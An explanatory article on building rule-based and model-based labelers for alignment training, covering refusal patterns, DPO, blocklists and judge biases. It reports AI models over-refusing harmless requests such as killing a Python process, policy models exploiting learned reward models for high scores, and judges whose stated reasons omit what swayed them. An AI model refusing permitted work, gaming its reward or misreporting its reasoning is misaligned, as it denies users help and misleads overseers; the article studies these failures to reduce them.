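# Rule-based and model-based labelers for building alignment training data

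## What a labeler produces and what training does with it

Language models first learn to write by predicting text, and after this stage a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers then train it further to answer useful requests well and decline dangerous ones. This later stage, called alignment training, relies largely on labels, which are short judgments attached to prompts and responses, such as "this response is better than that one" or "this text is harmful". One training set can contain hundreds of thousands of labels.

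A labeler is any procedure, human or automatic, that assigns these labels. Human labelers are slow and expensive, so developers automate much of the work. A rule-based labeler follows written conditions, such as a list of keywords or a small program. A model-based labeler uses the output of a trained model. If that model is a general language model prompted to do the labeling, it is called a judge. Models handle context better than rules do, but nobody can read a model's reasons from its weights the way anyone can read a rule. The choice of labeler matters because the model being trained, called the policy model, learns from the labels even when they are wrong.

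In the example used throughout, a user asks, "How do I kill a Python process?" Python is a programming language, and "kill" is the usual term for stopping a process, or running program. Response A gives the command. Response B apologizes and refuses to help with violence.

Models do write responses like B. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama 2 model answers nearly the same question with "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide assistance with illegal or harmful activities." For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, contrasting "kill a Python process" with "kill a person," for example. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, running with its original instructions, fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the model had become oversensitive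 to particular words. A bad labeler can teach a model this kind of over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

### Preferences, safety categories and behavior tags

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label recording which is better. For the Python question, the right label is "A over B". The label does not record whether either response is good or how much better one is than the other. The size of that gap still matters. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that using better models to write the responses brought no improvement over the developers' older preference data. Gains came once they built pairs with a strong contrast between the two responses.

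A safety category describes one text on its own. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a typical scheme, with categories such as violence, self-harm and personal information, and three severity levels: safe, "controversial" (for texts on which reasonable policies differ), and unsafe.

A behavior tag records what a response does, regardless of its topic. The important tag here is "refusal". Röttger and colleagues divide responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Partial refusal covers replies that decline and then answer anyway.

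A refusal tag adds information that a harm label lacks. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the Python question to show this. Responses A and B are both harmless, so a labeler that only detects harm gives them the same label, even though only one is a refusal. The dataset therefore has separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

Developers often build preference pairs from labels on single responses. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, does this for an agent that operates web pages. A checker marks each action PASS or FAIL, and each pair joins a passing action, which is preferred, with a failing action from the same page. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a version that uses scores. A judge scores several responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. A script averages each response's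 four scores, selects the top response as the preferred one and draws the rejected one from the rest. Averaging is a decision about values because it lets a gain in helpfulness offset a loss in honesty.

### Where the labels go

The simplest use is filtering. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label the responses in their training data and recategorized those that did not match the intended label. They then had people label a sample of 500 items, and GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92 percent of labels for prompt harm, 82 percent for response harm and 95 percent for refusal. A filter's mistakes change what the policy model trains on. If a keyword filter removes every prompt containing "kill", it also removes the Python question, and the model loses the chance to learn the right answer.

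Labels can also train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. During reinforcement learning, the policy model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used both paired comparisons and labels on single responses to train for reward. For helpfulness, the developers had a judge compare each pair of responses four times, shuffling which came first, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear gap in the average score. For safety, they used 106,000 prompts with responses individually marked "safe" or "unsafe".

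Reinforcement learning doesn't need a reward model when the labeler is a verifier, a program that can score the response directly. The DeepSeek developers scored mathematics by checking the final answer against the known one, and code by compiling it and running tests. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policy models exploit them to get high scores without doing better work. Even for general requests, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

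The remaining route, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy model directly on the pairs. Olmo 3 was trained with DPO before reinforcement learning, using pairs from both rule-based and model-based labelers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a fixed heuristic supplied 125,000 pairs and a GPT judge supplied another 125,000. A model trained only on the judged pairs agreed sycophantically with users less often than one trained only on the heuristic pairs.

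### How a wrong label pushes the policy model

A language model assigns a probability to any response, and training works by changing those probabilities. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response labeled as preferred (the "winner") and $y_l$ for the other one. The usual way to train a reward model $r$ is to minimize, over all pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is reversed.

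Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy model from before this training. The stand-in reward, written $h$ here, measures how far training has moved the probability of a response:

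$$h(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then the reward-model loss with $h$ in place of $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big).$$

The loss takes how much more likely the winner has become since training began, subtracts the same quantity for the loser, and penalizes the model when the difference is small or negative. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy model may drift from the reference.

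Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. With the correct label, $y_w$ is the command and $y_l$ is the apology, so the policy model becomes more likely to answer the Python question. Suppose a keyword list assigns the label instead, using the rule "if the prompt contains a listed word, prefer the refusal". The list contains "kill", so $y_w$ is now the apology. At the start of training, this produces a step of exactly the same size in the opposite direction, because the formula's only information about which response is better comes from the labeler.

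Later in training, a wrong label can affect the model more than a correct one. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by how badly the policy model's current ordering conflicts with the label. Suppose other, correct pairs have already taught the model to favor A, so that $h$ is higher by 2 for A than for B. A correctly labeled copy of the Python pair then has a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12. A copy with the label swapped has a weight of $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88, more than seven times as much. The model can degenerate without this weighting, but the weighting does not separate pairs the model has yet to learn from pairs labeled backwards.

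In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) isolated the effect of label direction by labeling the same 443 pairs twice. One set came from a hybrid labeler, in which a language model answers fixed questions about each text and written rules turn the answers into a label. The other came from the same language model acting as a judge. The two sets agreed on 350 pairs and gave opposite labels to the other 93. Lyu and Rahmani then trained a policy model with DPO on each set, repeating the training five times, and tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 40.47 percent of them after training on the hybrid's labels and 45.58 percent after training on the judge's. They detected no difference in how often it refused toxic prompts.

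Reversing about a fifth of the pairs in a small dataset changed over-refusal by five percentage points. This doesn't show that the hybrid is the better labeler, because the hybrid selected the pairs and nobody established which of the 93 disputed labels were right.

### From keyword list to judge

Automatic labelers differ in how much they can check. A keyword list checks only whether a word occurs, while a text pattern can also check the words around it. A pattern that matches "kill" followed by "someone", "him" or "her" lets the Python question through, but it also lets through "How do I get rid of my neighbor for good?" A program could run the command in response A and check whether the process stops. But most safety labels depend on whether a refusal was warranted, and no such test exists for that.

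Trained classifiers are models that have learned one labeling task from examples. The Qwen3Guard developers trained theirs on more than 1.19 million samples. To avoid the keyword problem, they included "How to make a cake" alongside "How to make a bomb", so that the classifier would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. A judge works from a prompt that sets out the criteria and needs no training of its own. A competent judge should recognize the programming question and prefer A. Hybrid labelers combine rules with a model. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), for example, has a model check narrow points, such as whether a response contains an apology.

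### Counting the errors

Developers evaluate a labeler by comparing its labels with reference labels, which people assign under a written guideline. Suppose people mark 20 of 100 prompts as harmful and a keyword list flags 25.

| | Harmful by the reference labels | Harmless by the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the keyword list | 15 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, here 15 of 25, or 60 percent. Recall is the share of truly positive items that the labeler flags, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. The Python question is one of the 10 false alarms, which lower precision and, once in the training data, teach the policy model to over-refuse. The 5 misses lower recall and can teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

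Precision depends on the data as well as on the labeler. If the same list kept its error rates on 1,000 prompts of which only 40 were harmful, it would catch 30 of the 40 and wrongly flag 120 of the 960 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 20 percent. Precision measured on a test set full of harmful prompts is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic.

Judges make both kinds of error too. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a judge with human labels for hate speech and found a precision of 0.817 and a recall of 0.918. About 18 of every 100 texts that the judge flagged were not hateful by the human labels, and it missed about 8 of every 100 texts that humans had labeled hateful. For preference pairs, the natural measure is a simple count of agreements, and careful studies also report Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance.

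### Repeatable, explainable and correct

People often call a labeler "reliable" without saying whether they mean that its labels are repeatable, explainable, or correct. A label is repeatable if the same input produces it again, explainable if someone can trace what produced it, and correct if it matches what the guideline requires. The keyword list's label for the Python question is wrong, even though it is perfectly repeatable and fully explained by the word "kill" in the prompt.

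Developers usually set a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, but its verdicts can still change when a trial is repeated. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a temperature of zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. A judge with consistent verdicts may still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two that had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but strongly favored responses in a particular position. Each pair was shown in both orders, so a judge that ignored position would pick each slot half the time. Qwen 3 8B picked one slot about 69 percent of the time.

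Later evidence suggests that a judge's written reasons don't reliably explain its verdicts, although *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, counted them as making the verdicts interpretable. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented dates to pairs of responses, one marked 1950 and the other 2025, and then swapped the dates. On creative writing, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first response by 71 percentage points, but none of its written reasons mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57 percent of its reasons on factual questions, and the swap still moved its choices by 32 points.

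Written rules give a more dependable trace of how a label was produced, but the trace covers only what happens after the rules receive their inputs. Lyu and Rahmani could recompute all 465 labels in their main dataset from stored records, without calling the language model again. Those records start with the model's answers to questions about each prompt. When six people answered the same questions for 200 prompts, the model had marked 43 as requests for step-by-step instructions where the human plurality had not. The rules treat a request for steps on a sensitive topic as grounds for refusal, so an error of this kind can train the policy model to refuse a harmless question, even though anyone can reproduce the label and trace it to a named rule.

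## Building a rule-based labeler

Every labeler needs a guideline, a written statement of what each label means. The guideline for a refusal tag might read, "The assistant declines to do what the user asked." A rule-based labeler can only test for features of the text such as words, punctuation, length and position, so its builder first has to decide which wording counts as declining.

Papers define refusal differently. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal only if it contains a sentence in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or is not allowed to do the task. Warnings and silent changes of subject don't count, but a response that refuses and then delivers the content does. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) also doesn't count responses that merely call a request illegal or unethical. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a broader definition that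 includes vague replies with no substance, because they give the user no answer to act on. It labels requests for clarification "ambiguous".

A phrase list can find explicit statements but not the absence of an answer, so researchers who want the broad definition tend to need a judge, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* does. Those who want a rule can use the narrow guideline if they accept that it leaves out responses with no explicit statement.

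### Word lists, patterns and programs

Odd entries in a word list can produce many matches at scale. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran a published list of racist and misogynist terms over samples of web pages. "Married to" and "of white" were among the list's five most frequent matches.

Developers usually write patterns as regular expressions, a compact notation for describing strings of text. A pattern's context window is the stretch of words it checks around a match. For example, a refusal pattern might accept "I can't" only when a verb such as "help" or "provide" comes within the next three words.

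Besides running code and checking mathematical answers, a program can count characters or check that a response follows a required format.

### Preparing the text and ordering the rules

Two texts that look the same to a reader can be different strings. Normalization removes such differences before matching, typically by converting text to lower case, removing extra spaces and replacing variant characters with a standard one.

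*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much text normalization matters. The study gave three small models prompts about people described as American or North Korean. Its rule labeled a response as a refusal if it contained "I cannot," "I can't" or "I'm not able," or if it was shorter than 50 characters. The original pattern used a straight apostrophe, so in one set of 360 responses it missed 20 refusals that had a curly apostrophe in "can't". All 20 were answers to North Korean prompts. Normalizing the apostrophes raised Llama 3.1's measured refusal rate for North Korean prompts from 1.15 to 1.76 times its rate for American ones.

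Keyword rules also have to account for word boundaries. A bare search for "kill" also finds "skill". A whole-word search avoids that but misses "killing", so the rule's author has to list each form. Regular expressions usually treat an apostrophe as the end of a word, so a whole-word search for "can" still matches inside "can't".

Sometimes two rules apply to one response. "I can't share the password, but here is how to reset it" contains both a refusal phrase and an answer. Whoever writes the rules has to state which one takes precedence, or add a label such as Röttger and colleagues' "partial refusal."

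A rule-based labeler also needs a way to handle responses that no rule matches. Many lists of refusal patterns label all of these as non-refusals, which groups ordinary answers with refusals whose wording nobody anticipated. A labeler can avoid this by abstaining, which means it labels a response only where its patterns are dependable and passes the rest to a person or a model.

Finally, a rule needs test cases, which are short texts with the label that the guideline gives them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used labeled examples to build a blocklist for removing documents that depict AI systems in conflict with people. Of the 529 documents labeled, 230 were of this kind, and the developers added words to the list, aiming to catch all 230 while removing less than 10 percent of the training data. The finished list also caught technical documents and essays about software, biology and military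 matters. Perfect recall on the examples that guided the list is weak evidence of how it will perform on other documents, so it is worth holding back some test cases until the rule is finished.

The patterns, normalization steps and test cases should share one version number. Each label should include the version number of the labeler that produced it, or nobody can reproduce the dataset after the labeler is next edited.

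### One refusal rule in three versions

Version 1 searches the whole response for "I can't" or "I'm sorry". It correctly labels the apology for not helping with the Python question. But it also flags praise such as "I can't recommend this book enough" and any answer that begins with condolences, and it misses polite deflections. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) includes "I'm here to help with positive and constructive interactions" in its judge prompt as an example of a subtle refusal, and that sentence contains neither phrase. Suppose the guideline here counts it as a refusal too.

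Version 2 fixes these three errors. "I can't" now counts only if "help", "assist", "provide" or "share" follows within three words, and "I'm sorry" no longer counts by itself. Any response under 100 characters that contains "I'm here to help with" also counts as a refusal. These changes create two new errors. The labeler misses the refusal "I can't recommend a dose for you" because "recommend" is not on the list, and it labels a short, friendly offer to help with an essay as a refusal because the offer contains "I'm here to help with".

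Version 3 adds "recommend" to the verbs. After normalization, its main pattern is:

`\bi (can't|cannot) (\w+ ){0,2}(help|assist|provide|share|recommend)\b`

Here `\b` marks a word boundary, and `(\w+ ){0,2}` allows up to two other words before the verb. Even when the pattern matches, "I can't" does not count if "enough" follows within five words. Version 3 abstains when the only match is the deflection phrase.

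| Response | Guideline | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with violence." | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| "I can't recommend this book enough." | not a refusal | refusal (wrong) | not a refusal | not a refusal |
| "I'm sorry to hear that. Here is a draft of the letter." | not a refusal | refusal (wrong) | not a refusal | not a refusal |
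| "I'm here to help with positive and constructive interactions." | refusal | not a refusal (wrong) | refusal | abstains |
| "I can't recommend a dose for you." | refusal | refusal | not a refusal (wrong) | refusal |
| "I'm here to help with your essay. Paste it in when you're ready." | not a refusal | not a refusal | refusal (wrong) | abstains |
| "I can't share enough detail to make that work." | refusal | refusal | refusal | not a refusal (wrong) |

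The exception that stopped the labeler from flagging the book review also makes it miss a real refusal in the last row. Limiting the exception to "recommend" would fix that row, but the table doesn't cover every error. For example, all three versions wrongly flag "I can't help but admire this plan", and none of the seven test cases catches this.

### Published refusal lists

Published lists make similar compromises. *Think Before Refusal* checks the whole response for about twenty phrases, including "I don't", which also matches "I don't think you need a permit." Such a broad list is reasonable there because people then reviewed the responses. The researchers were reluctant to rely on a model judge alone, since it might itself refuse a prompt that looks harmful.

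*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) converts the response to lower case, strips leading spaces, and searches only the opening for refusal phrases. This restriction makes short phrases such as "sorry" and "no," usable, although "No, you don't need a permit" would still count as a refusal.

Some rules combine phrase matching with other conditions. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) measures how often attacks get past a model's safety training. Its rule counts an attack as successful only if the response does not begin with an error or blocking message from the provider, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and is at least 10 characters long. A minimum length excludes empty replies, but it also excludes short answers such as "Paris." Kashif and colleagues did not apply their 50-character test to the part of their data where a correct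 answer was a single digit.

Their hand check gives some evidence on whether to search only the opening of a response. In one dataset the rule flagged 67 responses. In 54 of these the phrase came at the start, and all 54 were refusals. Of the 13 with a later match, nine were refusals and four were substantive answers that contained the phrase. Searching only the opening would have removed all four false hits but missed nine of the 63 confirmed refusals, or 14 percent. In the second dataset the choice would hardly have mattered, because 90 of the 91 matches came at the start. Only one person did the checking. All the confirmed refusals came from one model, so the trade-off could differ for another model.

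### What auditability buys

An unchanged rule gives the same output on every run and costs almost nothing to use. The phrase rule in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* can label all of the study's roughly 215,000 responses without any paid model calls.

People can also trace a rule-based label to the line that produced it. Kashif and colleagues tested whether tools for measuring bias, including a dictionary of hateful words called HurtLex, would detect that Llama 3.1 refused North Korean prompts more often. When they included the refusals, the ratio of HurtLex's North Korean scores to its American scores rose from 0.79 to 1.18. They traced the whole rise to the dictionary's entry for "can". The software had split "I can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal matched. Without that entry the ratio was 0.77, so the rise was not evidence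 that HurtLex could detect the unequal treatment. Researchers can't run the same check on a model judge, because it has no single line to delete.

Rules also let developers see exactly which labels an edit changes, by running the old and new versions on the same data and listing the differences. In the two datasets of Kashif and colleagues, the apostrophe fix changed 21 of 720 labels, adding 20 refusals and one false hit. A person can read all 21 responses before accepting the new version. With a model judge, the differences between an old and new prompt would also include verdicts that would have changed on a second run of the same prompt.

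### Where phrase rules fail

A phrase list misses wording that its author has never seen. The loss in accuracy can be moderate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90 percent of responses, compared with 96.3 percent for a trained classifier. But the errors are systematic. A list misses the same phrasing every time, so it undercounts refusals from a model that often uses that phrasing.

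Refusal phrasing differs between models and changes as developers release new ones. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) extended an older list with "I'm unable to", common in one model's refusals, and "I am not allowed to", common in another's. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how often judges decline to judge, warns that a detector built around one model family's refusal phrasing would report a rate of zero for every other family, which would look like a real result.

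One remedy is to rebuild the list from data. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* proposes collecting a small set of refusals from the model in question, extracting the word sequences that often open them, and keeping those that predict refusal. Someone still has to find the first refusals by other means and repeat the work for each new model.

Another problem with long lists is that their entries interact. With 30 phrases and 10 exceptions, there are 300 pairs in which an exception might wrongly cancel a match, as happened with "share enough detail". Some conditions may also have no effect. In the data of Kashif and colleagues, the length test flagged no response that the phrases had missed. Rule writers rarely delete such conditions because nobody is sure what depends on them.

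Abandoning rules does not resolve disagreement over labels either. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) rejected a cascade of simple heuristics in favor of a majority vote among three judges, but each pair of judges agreed on only 36 to 54 percent of items.

### The C4 blocklist

The best-documented failure of a word list comes from pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a large collection of English web pages from April 2019. Its developers dropped every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a false match removed only one suggestion, but in C4 a false match removed a whole page.

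Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without the word-list filter and found that the filter had removed 8 percent of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21 percent of the tokens, which are words or pieces of words (from 198 billion to 156 billion). Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary and found that only 16 clusters, holding 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive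 nor sexual.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated how often the blocklist removed documents in different dialects of English, using a model trained on tweets to identify each document's dialect. By their estimate, the list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. Slang on the list may have influenced the dialect model, but the gap is very large. Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to filter web text at all.

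Developers have only partly followed that advice. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) applies rules to web addresses instead, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score based on words in the address. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses language models and smaller classifiers to score how harmful each document is. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual model, trains a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removes the highest-scoring 5 percent of documents in each.

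Keyword matching is still common. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists it among the most widely adopted filters. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), one version of the filter first checks documents against a blocklist, which takes little compute, and sends those with two or more listed terms to a classifier. We don't know how common each method is, because many developers no longer describe their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no account of harm filtering for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

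Replacing the list with a classifier does not remove the skew. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters, including the C4 list, with three safety classifiers on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The C4 list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences in this set that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The classifier Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3 and 43.6 percent, counting its "controversial" label as a flag. The ratio is about 1.6 in both cases. Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged, although they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46).

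### Marking text instead of deleting it

A filter's false alarms matter less if the text stays in the training data. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using small models with 124 million parameters. They scored each sentence, or each line of code, and compared several ways of using the scores during pretraining.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" used a different kind of labeler for each of three goals. To reduce toxic language, it used a trained classifier called Detoxify. To protect personal information, it combined patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers with a model that recognizes names. To improve code style, it used a program that counts violations of Python's official style guide.

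Conditional training worked best overall. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each segment, depending on whether its score passed a threshold, and trained the model on both kinds. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Deleting low-scoring documents did better only on code style.

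The scorers that labeled the training data also measured success. This is a small concern for code style, because the scoring program nearly defines the standard. It is a bigger concern for toxicity, because Detoxify only approximates what people find toxic. If it misses some kind of insult, the model can keep producing that insult without affecting the score.

Later work still marks text but uses different marks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trains models with information about each document's source, which can be labeled without judging the content. Beginning the prompt with Wikipedia's address lowered such a model's toxicity score in Korbak and colleagues' test. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scores every document with a safety classifier and adds written reflections to those the classifier flags. An audit of 975 documents that the classifier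 had rated "severe" confirmed only 2.7 percent as severe and found 61 percent benign, including safety data sheets, source code and domain registration records. The developers accepted this error rate because a false alarm only adds a reflection to harmless text, while a miss leaves harmful text without one.

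## Building a model-based labeler

A model-based labeler starts from the same kind of guideline as a rule-based one, but nobody has to turn it into a list of phrases. The builder gives a model the guideline, or examples labeled under it, and uses the model's output as the label. It can catch a refusal whose wording nobody anticipated, but its labels also depend on choices that don't arise with a phrase list, such as which of two responses comes first in the model's input.

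### Three families

Changing a prompted judge's guideline only requires editing the prompt, and the judge can compare two responses as easily as it can label one.

Trained safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and WildGuard, can label millions of texts with little compute. But their labels largely reflect the definition of "harmful" used in their training examples.

A newer family of classifiers takes a written policy as input. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models (anyone can download them) that reason in text about the user's policy and then label content under it. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists offline labeling among the intended uses.

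A model that reads a policy may still apply it incorrectly. In one internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it had the right label for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 percent, the general model it was built from scored 32.5 percent, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2 percent. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better. A policy-reading model therefore makes most sense when the policy changes often or few labels exist.

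### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's labels. The researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and had a language model compare 182,831 pairs of responses for harmlessness. For each pair, the model saw the conversation, one of 16 principles chosen at random, and the two responses marked (A) and (B). The model's relative probabilities for (A) and (B) became the label.

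Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. With too much training, though, the models became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because these models started from a version already trained on its own revised answers.

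In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, and used each to train a policy model. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71 percent of the time, and the RLHF model's summaries 73 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88 percent of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76 percent for RLHF and 64 percent for the baseline.

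Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. For summaries, the reward model trained on PaLM's labels was less accurate, matching 74.2 percent of held-out human preferences, compared with 79.3 percent for the one trained on human labels. The two policy models still performed about equally well, so a labeler's accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of the model trained on its labels.

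*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes model-based labeling as replacing the probability that people prefer one response to another with a model's probability. It identifies two key questions, which are how well the two probabilities match and how the model's bias affects later training.

### Writing the rubric

The rubric is the part of the prompt that states what the judge must decide and which answers it may give. One of the principles in *Constitutional AI* begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" That question doesn't determine which response in the Python pair is better, because neither the command nor the apology is harmful. A judge that has to choose might pick the apology because it sounds more cautious. A better rubric for this pair would be: "Prefer the response that answers the request, unless the answer would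 help someone cause harm. Do not treat refusing a harmless request as safer."

Using a more capable judge doesn't fix a rubric that measures the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a study of AI agents working in teams. The study's judge was supposed to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but it flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. The same error appeared when labels from three capable judges were scored the same way. The error was also correlated with the condition under study, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

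Longer instructions don't reliably help. Lee and colleagues tested prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. Detailed instructions raised agreement with people on summaries from 76.1 to 77.4 percent but didn't raise it on helpfulness. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8 percent, while adding two examples to the short instructions raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4 to 72.1 percent. With short instructions, asking for reasoning before the verdict raised agreement on all three tasks, but only by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Gains this small on PaLM 2 may not carry over, so it is worth testing prompts on the data in question.

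### Scoring one response or comparing two

Scores suit safety categories and require fewer calls to the judge than comparisons. Scoring four responses to a prompt takes four calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve.

But scores often fail to separate good responses from slightly better ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that ratings varied between runs and bunched near the top of the scale. One remedy is to use the probability $P(i)$ that the judge assigns to each possible score $i$. Lee and colleagues took a weighted average over a scale from 1 to 10:

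$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i).$$

Suppose a judge's most likely score for each of two responses is 9. If it gives the first response a 9 with probability 0.7 and a 10 with probability 0.3, the average is 9.3. If it gives the second a 9 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1, the average is 8.9, so averaging breaks the tie.

Comparisons avoid the crowded rating scale but can contradict one another. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports cycles in which a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so no ranking fits all three labels. It also reports that a judge can give a response the lower score and still prefer it in a direct comparison. A dataset that mixes scores and comparisons can therefore contain conflicting labels.

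### Showing the pair in both orders

Suppose the Python command (response A) comes first and the judge assigns it a 0.80 probability of being the better response. When the command comes second, the judge assigns it 0.40. The average is 0.60, a weak preference for A. The 0.40 gap is the effect of position, apart from any variation between runs.

To see why averaging works, let $p$ be the judge's preference for A without any position effect, and let $\delta$ be the boost that a response gets from coming first. Then $p + \delta = 0.80$ and $p - \delta = 0.40$, which gives $p = 0.60$ and $\delta = 0.20$. The average removes the position effect completely only if both responses get the same boost from coming first.

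In this example, the label from a single call would depend entirely on the order of the responses, because the judge favors whichever comes first. It prefers A when A is first and B, with a probability of 0.60, when B is first. The builder should store the probabilities from both orders, since a judge that gave A a probability of 0.60 in both would have the same average but no position effect.

For judges that return only a verdict, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) distinguishes three patterns when the two responses are swapped. The judge may choose the same response both times, choose the same position both times, or make a choice in only one of the two orders. Only the first pattern is good evidence that the judge prefers one response to the other.

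Position effects differ between models in size and direction. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 Large chose the same slot even after the two responses were swapped for 18 percent of pairs, and that the smallest PaLM 2 model did so for 56 percent. In those cases, the large model usually favored the first slot, and the smallest almost always favored the second. A correction measured on one judge therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

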